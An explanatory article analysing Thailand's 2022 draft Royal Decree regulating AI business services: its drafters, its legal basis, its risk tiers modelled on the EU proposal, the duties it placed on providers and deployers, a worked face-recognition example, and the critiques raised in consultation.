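# Thailand's 2022 Draft Royal Decree on Business Services That Use AI

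## Who drafted the decree, and under what law

The draft Royal Decree on Business Operations that Use Artificial Intelligence Systems was a Thai government proposal to regulate businesses whose services use AI. The Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE), a body under the country's digital ministry, published it on 18 October 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Draft Royal Decree on Business Operations that Use Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft followed the AI law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021. It would ban some AI services, require providers of other risky ones to register, and impose milder disclosure duties on services such as chatbots.

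The draft never became law. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, still lists it as under deliberation, but that listing is out of date. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins wrote in March 2026 that Thailand had no unified AI legislation. A different agency released a full draft AI Act on 9 July 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026).

### Two agencies under one ministry

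That other agency is the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA). Both it and ONDE belong to the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, and outsiders easily confuse them. ONDE is the policy office. It was created with the ministry on 16 September 2016, and a 2017 Act made it the secretariat of the national commission on digital policy, as ONDE (2026) recounts in a report on AI in South-East Asia. ETDA, by contrast, supervises several kinds of online business. Its founding statute is the *Electronic Transactions Development Agency Act, B.E. 2562 (2019)* (B.E. is the Thai Buddhist calendar, 543 years ahead of the Western one).

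Some accounts credit the draft decree to both ONDE and ETDA, or do not say clearly who drafted it. The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance*, a 2025 news story, says Thailand has been crafting "two draft laws" since 2022 and quotes an ETDA adviser, but does not say which agency sponsored which. Lawyers who followed the drafts are clearer. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow, in *Thailand*, attribute the decree to ONDE and a separate bill to promote AI innovation to ETDA. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Thailand's draft AI law* does the same, and Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand's Draft AI Regulation* (2023) also attributes the decree to ONDE. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow practise at Baker & McKenzie, which carried out ETDA's own study with Thammasat University's law faculty. Their account carries particular weight because they had every reason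 to know what ETDA had produced.

ONDE drafted the decree, and ETDA drafted the promotion bill. The confusion is probably partly because ETDA administers the law under which ONDE chose to draft the decree.

### The authors

Netipatalachoochote and Pailler (2025), in *Developing Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Thailand*, report that ONDE worked on the text with scholars from the law faculty of Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok and with Chula Unisearch, the university's academic service centre. Theirs is the only account that mentions Unisearch.

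The faculty's role has better support, because two of its associate professors published some of the work. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang adapted their article, *Regulation on Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (2024), from a project on AI rules, measures and standards submitted to ONDE in 2022. The article recommends a royal decree under the Electronic Transactions Act, which is what ONDE released. It does not name the decree's drafters, but the two professors were very likely among them.

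According to the article, the research behind the draft compared how the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, China and the European Union regulated AI in self-driving vehicles, drones and facial recognition. Self-driving vehicles had the most rules. For drones, most of these countries had general aviation law but no rules specific to AI-controlled drones. Thailand had no specific rules on AI in facial recognition. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang wanted sector regulators to regulate such uses in detail, on top of a general minimum standard that Thailand lacked and the decree could supply.

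### The policy setting

Thailand already had a non-binding AI ethics guideline by then. ONDE had written it for developers, service providers and users, and the Cabinet approved it on 2 February 2021, according to Netipatalachoochote and Pailler.

The push for something stronger came from the national AI plan for 2022 to 2027, which the digital ministry and the ministry of higher education and science prepared jointly. The Cabinet approved it on 26 July 2022, after a presentation by its working committee and the head of NECTEC, the state electronics and computing research centre. The first of the plan's five strategies concerns ethics and regulation. According to ONDE's *Deep Dive into Thailand's AI Readiness*, the plan's targets include at least one AI-related law or regulation and 600,000 citizens with some awareness of the subject.

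A royal decree would have met that target just as an Act would. But regulation was a small part of the plan. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler list the goals of the other four strategies: investment in AI growing by 10% a year, 30,000 people with AI expertise, 100 new innovations earning at least 48 billion baht, and 600 organisations using AI in their operations. The government could have seen a strict decree as helping or hindering those goals. ONDE's draft came out twelve weeks after the Cabinet approved the plan, so the drafters must have started before then.

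### A decree instead of an Act

In Thailand, an Act goes through parliament before the king signs it, but a royal decree does not. The executive prepares the decree for the king to sign, and its authority comes from an Act that parliament has already passed. Their opening formulas show the difference. The king made the 2019 amendments to the Electronic Transactions Act "by and with the advice and consent" of the legislature, while a decree cites section 175 of the Constitution and the sections of the Act that allow it.

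Netipatalachoochote and Pailler describe the decree route as straightforward and prompt. However, a decree can do only what its parent Act permits, so ONDE could choose which AI businesses to cover and write the rules for them, but it could not create new crimes or raise the maximum fines.

Parliament passed the parent Act in 2001, mainly to give electronic contracts and signatures legal effect. The Act also included a chapter on "service businesses relating to electronic transactions", which ONDE needed for the decree. The *Electronic Transactions Act, B.E. 2544 (2001)*, in an English version from the Office of the Council of State, the government's legal drafting office, broadly defines a transaction as any act related to civil or commercial activity or to the affairs of the state. A transaction counts as electronic if any part of it uses electronic means. A chatbot sold by subscription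 easily fits these definitions, but it is less clear whether the software steering a car does.

### Notification, registration or a licence

The power to issue the decree is in section 32, whose current wording comes from the Office of the Council of State's *Electronic Transactions Act (No. 3), B.E. 2562 (2019)*. By default, anyone may run such a service business, but the government may issue a decree restricting a particular kind of business where this is necessary for financial and commercial security, for the reliability of electronic data systems, or to prevent loss to the public. The decree can require notification, registration or a licence before the business opens, and the choice among them must take account of how severe the likely harm is. The government must hold a public hearing before anyone recommends the decree, so ONDE's consultation was legally required.

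| Requirement | When the business may start | Sanctions for breaking the decree's rules | Maximum penalty for operating without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification (section 33) | On receipt of a certificate, which officials issue the same day | Order to stop the service until the fault is put right; removal from the list after 90 days | One year in prison, a fine of 100,000 baht, or both (section 44) |
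| Registration (section 33/1) | On approval, due within 30 days; provisionally after that if officials miss the deadline | Fine of up to 1 million baht; loss of registration for a repeat within a year or a failure to correct the fault | Two years in prison, a fine of 200,000 baht, or both (section 44/1) |
| Licence (section 34) | On the grant of a licence | Fine of up to 2 million baht; loss of the licence on the same grounds | Three years in prison, a fine of 300,000 baht, or both (section 45) |

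These figures date from a 2019 amendment. The original Act had put notification and registration under the same rules, with a fine of up to 1 million baht and a maximum sentence of one year for both. The amendment separated them, dropped the fine for businesses that need only notify, and doubled the maximum penalties for operating without registration. It also lengthened the sentence for operating without a licence from two years to three.

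Registration matters most for the draft decree because high-risk services would have had to register. A registered AI company that broke the rules would have faced a fine of at most 1 million baht per order, a small sum for a large technology firm. Losing its registration was the more serious threat, since continuing to operate after that is a crime under section 44/1.

Any decree of this kind must provide for compensation or other remedies for people who suffer loss from the business. Whatever ONDE wrote, section 34/2 would also have let officials demand documents, enter a provider's premises during the day or in working hours, and seize evidence.

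Section 32 contains no express power to ban a type of service, yet the draft's top tier consisted of prohibited services. The drafters could perhaps have treated a ban as one of the rules that every operator must follow, but notification, registration and licensing are all ways of letting a business open, and it is a stretch to derive a list of banned services from them.

ONDE drafted the decree, but the Act also gives a central role to its sister agency, ETDA. ETDA is the secretariat of the Electronic Transactions Commission, which advises the minister on new decrees. A decree may name any state agency as supervisor, and if it names none, ETDA takes the role.

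### The two precedents of 2022

Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang point to two 2022 decrees as examples of the method. The king signed both on 22 December and they appeared in the Government Gazette the next day, so neither was law when ONDE published its AI draft two months earlier.

The closer match is ETDA's *Royal Decree on the Operation of Digital Platform Service Businesses* (2022), which rests on sections 32 and 33 and took effect 240 days after publication. It uses notification, the lightest of the three requirements, but also imposes other duties. A company must notify ETDA if its platform earns more than 50 million baht a year in Thailand or has more than 5,000 monthly users. Smaller platforms submit brief details. ETDA can require the largest platforms to assess and reduce their risks, appoint compliance officers and submit to outside audits. These are platforms that earn over 300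 million baht from one type of service or over 1 billion baht in all, or that reach more than a tenth of the population. Foreign platforms with users in Thailand must also notify ETDA and appoint a local contact. The decree was good evidence that duties imposed under section 32 could be graded by risk and apply to companies abroad.

The second precedent is ETDA's *Royal Decree on Supervision of Service Businesses Relating to Digital Identification* (2022), which covers services that check who a person is online. It requires a licence, admits only companies and similar legal entities, and took effect after 180 days. It is a weaker precedent because it rests on section 34/4 rather than section 32. The Office of the Council of State's *Electronic Transactions Act (No. 4), B.E. 2562 (2019)* shows that parliament added section 34/4 specifically for digital identity services. Parliament had never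 passed anything comparable for AI, so ONDE had to rely on the general power in section 32.

### The European model

For the content of the rules, the drafters had the European Commission's proposal of April 2021. It defined an AI system as software that uses listed techniques, from machine learning to logic-based and statistical methods, to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. It then sorted systems into four tiers, which Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang set out as follows:

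- **Unacceptable risk:** systems that clearly threaten people's safety, livelihoods or rights, such as social scoring by governments. The proposal banned these.
- **High risk:** systems that had to meet strict conditions before going on the market. Providers needed to assess and reduce risks, use high-quality data, log the system's activity, document it for the authorities, inform users clearly, arrange human oversight, and reach a high level of robustness, security and accuracy.
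- **Limited risk:** systems such as chatbots, subject to duties of transparency.
- **Minimal risk:** everything else, with no new duties.

Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang stress that this approach was a way to assess risk, not a licensing system. It was hard to fit to the Thai Act because the European rules for high-risk AI apply to systems, which must comply before they reach the market, while the Act applies to businesses, which must deal with an official before they open. A company with twenty AI products is one business under the Act, but the European proposal requires a separate classification for each product. To combine the two, the drafters had to put European tests for products inside a Thai scheme for registering firms.

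The Thai drafters were also copying the EU's AI Act while it was still under negotiation. The EU's institutions reached a provisional agreement only in December 2023. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

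## What the draft would have required

ONDE wrote the draft in Thai. The main accounts of its provisions are short summaries by law firms and a longer article by Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, which cites individual articles of the draft. Their article compares the draft with the final EU Act of 2024, but the Thai drafters had only the 2021 proposal. Some of the differences it lists are therefore provisions the EU added after that proposal, rather than ones the Thai drafters left out.

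The definitions in *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Guidelines 1.0* (โชคสุวัฒนสกุล, บุญอร่ามเรือง and colleagues, 2022) are good evidence of what the decree's drafters meant by the same terms, though they are not the decree's own. Chulalongkorn University's law faculty published these voluntary guidelines two months after the draft. The six authors include Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang, and they were also working on AI rules for ONDE while writing the guidelines.

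### The definition of AI

Under the draft, an AI system was a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, in line with objectives that people set. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, such systems could have different levels of autonomy, and the definition named five kinds of technique:

- machine learning
- methods based on logic and knowledge
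- statistical methods
- Bayesian estimation (updating a probability as new data arrive)
- search and optimisation

The drafters seem to have combined two foreign texts. The main sentence is very close to a 2019 definition that Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang quote from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The techniques match those in the first annex of the EU proposal.

The techniques listed in the draft cover a great deal of ordinary software. A regression that forecasts a shop's sales is a statistical method, and a program that plans delivery routes uses search and optimisation. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang themselves argue that the technique should not decide whether a regulator treats something as AI, so it is a little odd that the draft included a list. The EU later dropped its own list. But the broad definition would have placed little burden on most businesses, because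 the draft's duties depended on a system's purpose. A route planner, for example, would have counted as AI without triggering any duties.

Generated text and images fit the definition less well. The EU proposal listed "content" among AI's outputs, but the OECD wording and Tilleke & Gibbins' summary of the draft do not include it. Generative systems probably still qualified, since the draft had rules for chatbots and deepfakes. But ONDE published the draft six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the drafters were clearly not thinking mainly of generative systems.

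### Prohibited services

Tilleke & Gibbins list four kinds of prohibited system. The first covertly influences people through subliminal techniques, which use signals people do not consciously perceive. The second carries out social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or personal characteristics. The third would "access sensitive personal information like age or disabilities". The fourth carries out real-time remote biometric identification in public areas. Under the Thai guidelines, this kind of identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data, such as faces, with a reference database, when the system's user does not know beforehand whether a given person will be there.

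The third item is almost certainly a mistake in the summary. The EU proposal also had four prohibitions, and three of them match the other items on this list. The remaining one banned systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability to distort its members' behaviour in a way likely to cause harm, such as a talking toy that coaxes children into dangerous stunts. Drafters who were following the proposal so closely would be unlikely to replace this with a ban on access to data. Such a ban would also have made little sense. Read literally, it would outlaw any AI service that asks for a date of birth, as well as software that adapts a website for blind users. Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act already restricts the use of data on disability, and it does not classify age as sensitive.

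The European bans also had limits that Tilleke & Gibbins do not mention. The 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. It banned real-time biometric identification in public only when used for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searching for missing children. The Thai drafters could hardly have copied these limits unchanged, because the decree was to regulate service businesses. A ban on social scoring by the state would have had little effect in such a decree, and a ban on scoring by private firms would have gone further than the EU proposal. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang describe finding missing persons and tracking suspects under an arrest warrant as good uses of face recognition, so they may well have wanted exceptions of their own.

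It is also unclear how fixed the list was. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ (2025), researchers at the Thailand Development Research Institute, a policy think tank, report in *การเดินหน้ากฎหมายปัญญาประดิษฐ์ของไทย* that the draft let state agencies decide which types of AI to prohibit and set penalties for users who broke the rules. Their account is compatible with Tilleke & Gibbins' if the draft named four types and let officials define them further or add to them. In that case, a business could not have relied on the decree alone to know what was illegal.

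### Which services were high-risk

Article 8 covered services whose AI systems may cause unfair discrimination or affect a person's rights and liberties, as specified in Annex C. In Netipatalachoochote and Pailler's translation, the article treats these services as having a high risk "towards security". The phrase sounds odd for a rule about discrimination, but it may echo the parent Act's reference to financial and commercial security.

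ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ give systems in critical infrastructure and systems for surveillance or face recognition as examples of high-risk AI. Both are also on the EU's list. INNOQ's *Annex III* gives the 2024 version, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Annex C probably followed the same list, at least in outline. C is the third letter, and the high-risk list was the third annex in the EU proposal.

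A provider would have had to decide for itself whether its service was on the list. If it decided the service was not, it would have had nothing to file. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler contrast this with the EU Act, under which a provider that considers a listed system harmless must document its reasons and still register the system. The comparison is fair for the two texts as they stand, but the EU added this procedure during negotiations. Under the 2021 proposal, every listed system was high-risk, and providers could not claim an exception.

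The Thai guidelines instead define a high-risk system as one that scores high on a risk assessment, which covers the effects on people and the planet, the economic context, the data, the model, and the task and its output. One of the worked examples is a credit scoring system. The same circle of academics produced both this scoring method, for voluntary use, and the decree's list. A list is easier to enforce, but it misses harmful uses that nobody thought to include.

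### What providers owed

The guidelines define a provider as a person, company or state agency that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. The draft would have required the provider of a high-risk service to register with the authority, keep "appropriate measures" in place for as long as it offered the service, and correct the system if it fell short of those measures.

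Netipatalachoochote and Pailler list seven appropriate measures. Where the guidelines cover a term, the explanation in this table draws on them, so the decree's wording may have differed.

| Appropriate measure | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Finding and reducing risks, and keeping track of those that remain |
| Data governance | Checking the data that go into the system, including for gaps |
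| Technical documentation | Describing how the system works, how people control it and what risks it may pose |
| Logging | Recording events in the system automatically |
| Guidance for deployers | Telling the businesses that use the system how to use it and for what purpose |
| Human oversight | Giving people a role in preventing or reducing harm, including under foreseeable misuse |
| System monitoring | Gathering experience from systems already in use, to find faults that need correcting |

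The first six measures match the EU's first six requirements for high-risk systems, in the same order. The EU's seventh is accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it treats monitoring after sale as a separate duty. The guidelines have a chapter on these three subjects, so the academics had not overlooked them. They may have meant risk management to cover them in the decree. If it did not, a provider could have met all seven measures with a system that was often wrong.

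The draft was also much less detailed than the European text, which devotes a separate article to each requirement. A provider could write its own risk controls or adopt them from an outside document, presumably something like an international technical standard. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, subregulations would have set the criteria and procedures for each kind of service.

Registration would have been the duty with the most legal force, because the parent Act makes it a crime to operate unregistered. Digital Policy Alert accordingly classifies the whole draft as a business registration requirement. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler say providers would have registered their systems, but the Act registers businesses. Perhaps a company with three high-risk services would have registered once and listed all three. The EU requires an entry for each system, and *Annex VIII* of its Artificial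 Intelligence Act lists what the provider must submit, beginning with its name, address and contact details. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler do not mention an equivalent list in the draft decree.

After registration, the authority would have had to issue the provider with a mark of compliance. This obligation was the authority's, although Netipatalachoochote and Pailler count it among the provider's, and the provider would not have had to display the mark. In the EU, by contrast, the provider affixes the CE marking itself and by doing so declares that the product meets the legal requirements.

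### The conformity assessment

The summaries conflict on whether a provider would have had to prove that its system met the requirements before offering it. Tilleke & Gibbins write that high-risk systems were "subject to a conformity assessment". Netipatalachoochote and Pailler find no duty to carry out such an assessment or to draw up a declaration of conformity.

The draft very probably required no assessment, as Netipatalachoochote and Pailler say. They go through the provider's duties one by one, and the missing assessment is one of their main criticisms. Tilleke & Gibbins mention an assessment only once, in a sentence about how regulation increases with risk that would describe the EU proposal equally well. A third account, by Timrat, Asavathongkul and Wijitvongtong (2025) in *Technology M&A 2025*, also mentions no assessment and summarises the high-risk tier as "requiring registration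 and risk management". Tilleke & Gibbins may have carried the term over from the EU text, or used it loosely for the officials' review of an application.

The draft departed from the European model by leaving out the assessment and the declaration, both of which the 2021 proposal already required. It also left out the proposal's requirement for a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the company designs, tests and checks its products. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler add that the draft did not require high-risk systems to be accessible to people with disabilities, but the 2021 proposal did not require this of providers either.

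The compliance mark would therefore have shown that a provider had registered, but customers could easily have mistaken it for a sign that someone had tested the system.

### Deployers, importers and distributors

A deployer, which the guidelines call a user, is a business or agency that uses an AI system under its own authority. The draft would have required the deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions, report risks to the authorities and store the system's logs. The deployer would also have shared the provider's duty to maintain the appropriate measures, as far as it controlled them.

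Netipatalachoochote and Pailler compare these three duties with seven in the EU Act. The gap was smaller in 2022, because the 2021 proposal for the Act did not include two of the seven. Those two are duties to assign competent people to oversee the system and, for some deployers, to assess its impact on fundamental rights before using it. The European Parliament introduced the impact assessment during the negotiations. The proposal did require users to monitor the system, report risks and keep logs, much as the Thai draft did. The clearest omission from the Thai draft is a European duty to make sure that the data a deployer feeds into the system are relevant to its purpose.

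According to Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, deployers would have had to report only "national risks", which suggests something on the scale of a power failure. The term may come from the EU proposal, which told users to report risks by referring to an article on systems "presenting a risk at national level". That meant a risk that one member state's authorities would handle, as opposed to the EU as a whole. Thailand has only a national level, so the distinction would have served no purpose there. If the drafters did take the term from the EU proposal, they probably meant deployers to report any serious risk to health, safety or rights.

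A single provision covered importers and distributors. In the guidelines, an importer is a person or company in Thailand that brings in a system under a foreign name or trademark, and a distributor passes a system along the supply chain without changing it. Both had to ensure that the system was registered and complied with the law, and to take corrective action if it did not. The draft did not specify how they should check. In the EU, an importer must verify that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment and prepared the documents. The Thai draft required no such assessment, so an importer had less to verify. It also lacked the EU's rules on storage and transport, which suit machinery better than online services.

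The Thai draft's lack of a rule on altered systems is more serious. Under the EU proposal, a company took over the provider's duties if it put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified it or changed its purpose. Under the Thai draft, if a reseller retrained a registered system on its own data and the result was faulty, the original provider could say that the retrained version was not its product, and the reseller could say that it was not the provider.

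### Transparency duties

The lowest regulated tier would have required disclosure. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler name chatbots, biometric identification and deepfakes (generated or altered images, audio or video that look or sound real) as its subjects. The corresponding article in the EU proposal required businesses to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and to label deepfakes.

The Thai draft matches the European rules less closely on biometrics. The European disclosure rule applied to systems that read emotions or categorize people by their biometric data, while systems that identify people were in the higher tiers. If Netipatalachoochote and Pailler's summary is precise, biometric identification appeared in all three tiers of the Thai draft. Live identification in public was prohibited, other face recognition could be high-risk, and people had a right to know about biometric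 identification.

### Foreign providers and exempt sectors

Providers outside Thailand would have had to comply if they served users in Thailand, even for free. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, these providers would have had to appoint a local representative and meet the registration requirements. The representative rule was stricter than the one in the EU proposal, which required a representative only where there was no identifiable importer. The representative would have given officials someone to contact in Thailand, but it is unclear from the summaries whether the representative would have been liable for the provider's failures.

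The draft exempted AI systems supervised by certain regulators, including the Bank of Thailand (the central bank) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The exemption applied only if the regulator's own rules ensured transparency and fairness to at least the decree's standard. A bank's credit scoring system could therefore have fallen under either the decree or the central bank's rules, depending on whether the central bank's rules met that standard. This fits the idea of the decree as a general minimum standard, but it is not clear who would have judged whether a regulator's rules met it.

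### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company in Singapore sells an online face recognition service. A shopping centre in Bangkok wants to use it to search recorded camera footage for people it has banned for theft.

The company would first have to classify the service, which is AI because it uses machine learning. The draft would prohibit live identification in a public area, but this service searches recordings. The company would need to know how long after recording a search stops counting as real-time, and whether a privately owned shopping centre is a public area. The EU proposal defined both terms, and Thai subregulations would have had to if the decree did not.

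After deciding that its service is legal, the company checks Annex C, which gives face recognition as an example of high-risk AI. A false match could also affect someone's rights, so the company treats its service as high-risk. It appoints a representative in Bangkok and applies for registration. Later rules would have had to settle what goes into the application, whether the company must register again after a major update, and how the supervising agency, by default ETDA, would assess AI systems. The company describes its seven measures on paper, but nobody tests the software.

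The authority approves the application and issues the mark. A Thai importer would have to check the registration, but here the shopping centre buys the service directly from the company. The centre follows the company's instructions, monitors the results and stores the logs. The rules would also have had to set how long it must keep them.

After four months, security guards notice that the system keeps matching women over 60 with the wrong people. The guards have already stopped several innocent shoppers. The centre may have to report this, depending on what counts as a "national risk". A cautious manager would report it anyway and tell the company.

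The company now has to correct the system. It finds that its training data contained few older women, which is a failure of data governance, and retrains the model on better data. It also has to persuade the authority that the new version is good enough. The draft gave no method for measuring compliance, so the company and the officials could disagree about what error rate is acceptable, or whether it must be the same for every age group. Until a subregulation set a figure, the officials would have had to use their own judgement. If they found a breach, they could fine the company, and if it failed to correct the fault, they could cancel its registration.

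Suppose the shopping centre then connects the service to its live cameras, against the company's instructions. This use is probably prohibited, but the company did not choose it. Under the EU proposal, a user that changed a system's purpose in this way legally became its provider. The Thai draft had no equivalent rule, so officials would have had to rely on the penalties for users that ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ describe, or treat the centre as having failed in the duties it shared with the company.

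## The consultation and the positions on the draft

According to Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, ONDE held seven workshops on the draft and then a public hearing on 18 and 19 October 2022. Tilleke & Gibbins and Timrat and colleagues also report a consultation in late 2022, but neither mentions workshops. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler's footnote for this passage cites a study of overloaded trucks in Thailand, so readers cannot trace the number of workshops to a source. The hearing dates are better supported, because ONDE published the draft on 18 October.

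That left people almost no time to read the text before the hearing, unless ONDE had circulated it earlier. It may well have, since ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ date the draft's preparation to around April 2022, and the workshops could have discussed earlier versions.

It is unclear who attended the hearing or what they said. The lawyers and academics who have written about the draft cite no list of participants or summary of comments from ONDE, which may never have published either. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ link to a copy of the hearing document on a non-government website, although they link to the government's consultation portal for ETDA's promotion bill. Most of what follows therefore comes from articles and seminars after the hearing.

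### The drafters' case

Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang start from the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book. A new technology is easy to change while few people use it, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, the technology is widespread and hard to change. Their example is the internet. Its designers left security mostly to the computers at each end of the network, which helped it grow quickly, but attacks and fraud grew later. For AI, they propose assessing risks early and monitoring them afterwards.

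To find the gap in Thai law, they ask two questions about any rule. Does it apply generally or only to one sector? And does it apply before harm, to prevent it, or afterwards, to punish and compensate? Their examples from existing law and regulation fit into a grid:

| | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Merger control; the digital platforms decree | Civil liability for wrongs; computer crime; abuse of market dominance |
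| **One sector** | Standard health insurance contracts; security standards for critical information systems | Traffic offences; food and drug offences; communications offences |

For AI, they found the top left box empty because no general rule required a business to reduce the risk beforehand, although a victim could go to court after the harm. They accept that prevention has a cost, and think it makes sense only where it works better than dealing with the harm afterwards and the risks are clear enough to manage.

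Sector regulators would have built on the decree's minimum standard. The transport department would have written rules for self-driving vehicles, the civil aviation authority for drones, and the police and Bangkok's city government for face recognition. A common minimum would also have helped with uses that have no obvious regulator, such as software that screens job applicants.

They proposed a decree because they wanted the law to serve only this one purpose. They note that ETDA recommended an Act because its study also covered testing centres, data sharing and standard contracts.

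This is a good argument for some preventive rules, but a weaker one for introducing them in 2022. The drafters' own test requires the risks to be clear enough to manage, and the Collingridge dilemma suggests that they are not clear early in a technology's development. Their article also expressly leaves aside investment, the promotion of AI and the role industry should play, so it does not answer the main business objections.

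### Business objections

The Artificial Intelligence Entrepreneur Association of Thailand feared that the final decree would depart from the academics' draft and follow the ministry's preferences, Netipatalachoochote and Pailler report. This objection was more to the process than to the rules, which suggests that the association could have tolerated the academics' version. The fear was reasonable because a decree does not go through parliament, so businesses might have learned of a late change only from the final text. The draft also left many details to subregulations, which officials could write later. But the report is second-hand, its footnote is the same irrelevant one about trucks, and it does not explain which changes the association expected.

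Other Thai business figures spoke about AI law during 2023 and early 2024 without naming the decree. The most developed argument comes from Jatusripitak's *Principles for Regulating the Provision and Use of AI in Thailand*, an essay on ETDA's website. Jatusripitak, who runs the technology company ViaLink, accepts the EU's risk tiers as a framework for Thailand but thinks the government should not begin with a new law. The essay argues that Thai firms have been slow to adopt digital technology, and that many have done so only superficially. If strict rules make AI more expensive to use, it argues, Thai firms will adopt it more slowly than their competitors abroad and lose ground to them. Jatusripitak therefore wants the government to cut the cost of using AI first and deal with the harmful effects afterwards.

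Jatusripitak also doubts that official rules can prevent the damage, because AI systems are hard to investigate and the people behind them may be scattered around the world. The essay recommends ethical standards for the industry, severe penalties, and faster procedures once damage has happened. Most of this belongs in the right-hand column of the drafters' grid. But penalties, like preventive rules, are hard to enforce against foreign companies that a court cannot reach. The draft at least required foreign providers to have a representative in Thailand.

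Another objection was that Thailand already had enough law. Montri Stapornkul, head of data protection at the telecoms company True, argued at a seminar the company organised that existing legislation had set clear frameworks for the use of data, according to The Nation's *Does Thailand Need to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2024). He cited the Personal Data Protection Act and the telecoms regulator's privacy rules. True also had its own AI charter, covering good intent, fairness, privacy and transparency. Stapornkul's point is fair for personal data, but many of the draft's duties addressed other problems. For example, a company that collects data lawfully can still sell a credit scoring system that nobody supervises and whose limits its customers do not understand.

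ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ argue that an overly strict law could hold back Thai developers and leave the country reliant on foreign AI, especially as digital regulations multiply and overlap. They wrote for an institute founded by Grab, the South-East Asian ride-hailing and delivery company, though the views are their own. The draft covered foreign providers too, so it did not formally favour them. In practice, a large foreign company already preparing for the EU's rules could have complied more cheaply than a Thai start-up. The two researchers give no figures for this effect. They also favour limits on AI that endangers life or safety, with specific requirements for each industry, which is close to what the drafters wanted.

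There is little evidence of organised business opposition to the decree itself. Global Law Experts' *AI*, a note on ETDA's 2025 consultation, mentions unnamed critics who called the 2022 and 2023 drafts broad and burdensome. BSA, a trade group for software companies, filed comments in August 2023 on ETDA's promotion bill, not on the decree.

### The rights criticism

Netipatalachoochote and Pailler think the draft required too little of businesses. They first compare how the EU and Thailand prepared to regulate AI. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights studied AI's effects on people's rights, drawing on 91 interviews with experts. The European Commission then identified risks to dignity, personal data, equal treatment and fair trials. Thailand gave no public body a comparable task.

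In their view, the weak preparation led to weak duties. A provider could declare that its system had the required features without testing it. A deployer mainly had to follow the provider's instructions, even though it is closer to the people a system affects and may notice dangers that the provider could not foresee. They add that stronger protection would help business, because customers and investors would trust Thai AI more.

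Most of their evidence about the preparation concerns the wrong agency. The business-oriented projects they list, such as the promotion bill, the plans for a testing centre and a governance guide for executives, came from ETDA and its partners. ONDE's earlier work was an ethics guideline that they themselves describe as consistent with the EU's. The decree's drafters also cared about rights. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang begin their article with privacy, bias and the role of human judgment, and the draft defined high-risk services partly by their effect on rights and liberties.

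The criticism of the duties is harder to dismiss, but it mixes duties already in the 2021 proposal with ones the EU added later.

| Missing from the Thai draft | In the EU's 2021 proposal? |
|---|---|
| Conformity assessment and declaration of conformity | Yes |
| Quality management system | Yes |
| Provider's duties for a company that substantially alters a system | Yes |
| Deployer's duty to use relevant input data | Yes |
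| Importer's check that the provider has done the assessment | Yes |
| Deployer's assessment of the impact on fundamental rights | No |
| Deployer's duty to assign competent people to oversee the system | No |
| Written reasons for treating a listed system as harmless | No |
| Accessibility for people with disabilities | No |

The absence of a rights impact assessment is no evidence that the drafters put business first, because the European Parliament had not yet added one for them to copy. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang did know about conformity assessment, however, since their own summary of the proposal mentions that high-risk systems had to pass tests before going on the market. The parent Act probably didn't prevent the drafters from including this requirement, since ETDA's platforms decree, under the same Act, provides for outside audits. The drafters most likely wanted a simpler and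 cheaper scheme, which supports Netipatalachoochote and Pailler's reading.

A summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, *The global movement toward increased AI regulation*, probably doesn't contradict this. It lists "Assessment of Compliance" among the draft's subjects, but the phrase comes after registration and alongside monitoring, so it more likely refers to officials checking businesses that were already operating.

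The European assessment was also less demanding than Netipatalachoochote and Pailler imply. Under the 2021 proposal, providers of most listed high-risk systems would have assessed their own products. An outside body would have been required mainly for biometric identification, and only if the provider had not fully applied official standards. If the Thai draft had adopted the same rule, providers would have had to check their own systems and sign a declaration. Officials could have held them responsible for false declarations, but most systems would still have had no independent test.

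The comparison with the EU's 2024 Act is reasonable as advice to Thailand. The fact that the EU also lacked a safeguard in 2021 does not help someone denied a loan by a biased system. Ministers could still have revised the draft when Netipatalachoochote and Pailler wrote, and the two suggest adding the missing duties through supplementary announcements. However, their comparison overlooks the compensation or other remedy that the parent Act required.

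### Where the sides disagree

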